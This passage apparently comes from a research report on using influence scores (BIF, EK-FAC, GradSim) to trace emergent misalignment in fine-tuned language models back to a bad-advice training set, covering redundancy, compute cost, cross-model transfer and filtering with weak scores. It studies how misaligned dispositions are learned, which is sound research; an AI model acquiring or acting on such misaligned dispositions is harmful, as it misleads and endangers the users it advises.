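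This redundancy is a basic problem for influence scores, which measure slopes at the full data set. If 295 examples have about the same effect as 5,900, the slope at 5,900 may be close to zero. Adding up the influence of all the examples could then make it look as if the data set had almost no effect. The scores can still rank the examples, as the removal tests show, but they may not measure how much of the disposition came from this data set.

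The covariance formula offers a possible remedy. Suppose every example in a group G has the same weight t, and raise t gradually from 0 to 1. For the full posterior, the total change in the average of an observable is exactly

E₁[φ] − E₀[φ] = −∫₀¹ Σ Covₜ(ℓᵢ, φ) dt,

where the sum runs over the examples in G, and the subscripts show the value of t used for sampling. In practice, one would run the sampler at several values of t and average the results. The local version has the drawback that a penalty centred on the misaligned network could preserve the misalignment even at t = 0, so it might be better to centre the penalty on the model before fine-tuning.

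A model can also learn something from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Misra and Mahowald in which transformers learned an unusual English construction ("a beautiful five days") to some extent from related constructions, even after it was removed from the training data. A disposition such as honesty could similarly come from millions of texts that never mention it. The best description of its source might then be a kind of text rather than a list of documents. One could score whole groups of texts by averaging their losses.

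### Corpus size and weak scores

Scoring a whole pretraining corpus with the BIF would take far more computation than training on it. Even in the reward-model study, evaluating 74,508 pairs at 400 draws required about 30 million evaluations, roughly 130 times the computation of training on the pairs once. The whole sampling stage took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors.

One way to reduce computation is to reuse one model's results for other models. Weights computed on Gemma 2 9B raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter version and by 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, scores from other models were generally less effective than a model's own, and for some data sets the rankings from two models were negatively correlated. The findings may differ because a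 preference for length reflects an obvious property of the training pairs, whereas emergent misalignment depends more on what a particular model has already learned.

Accuracy is a further obstacle, since the BIF's LDS on Pythia-14M was only half of EK-FAC's, a gap that Kreer and colleagues expect better sampling to close. Weak scores can still be good enough for filtering a data set, even when they are unreliable for identifying the source of a behaviour. Suppose the scores of 5,900 examples have a correlation of 0.2 with their true effects, and both are normally distributed. Removing the fifth of examples with the highest scores would then give 20% of the improvement over random removal that a perfect ranking would give. But the example with the highest score would still have more than a one-in-five chance of having a below-average effect.

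The bad-advice data would allow a direct test of the BIF on a disposition. Scoring 5,900 examples and 440 answers at 2,000 draws would take about 13 million forward passes, considerably fewer than the reward-model study needed. Repeating the removals with BIF scores would show whether removals based on those scores change misalignment more than removals based on EK-FAC or GradSim scores.
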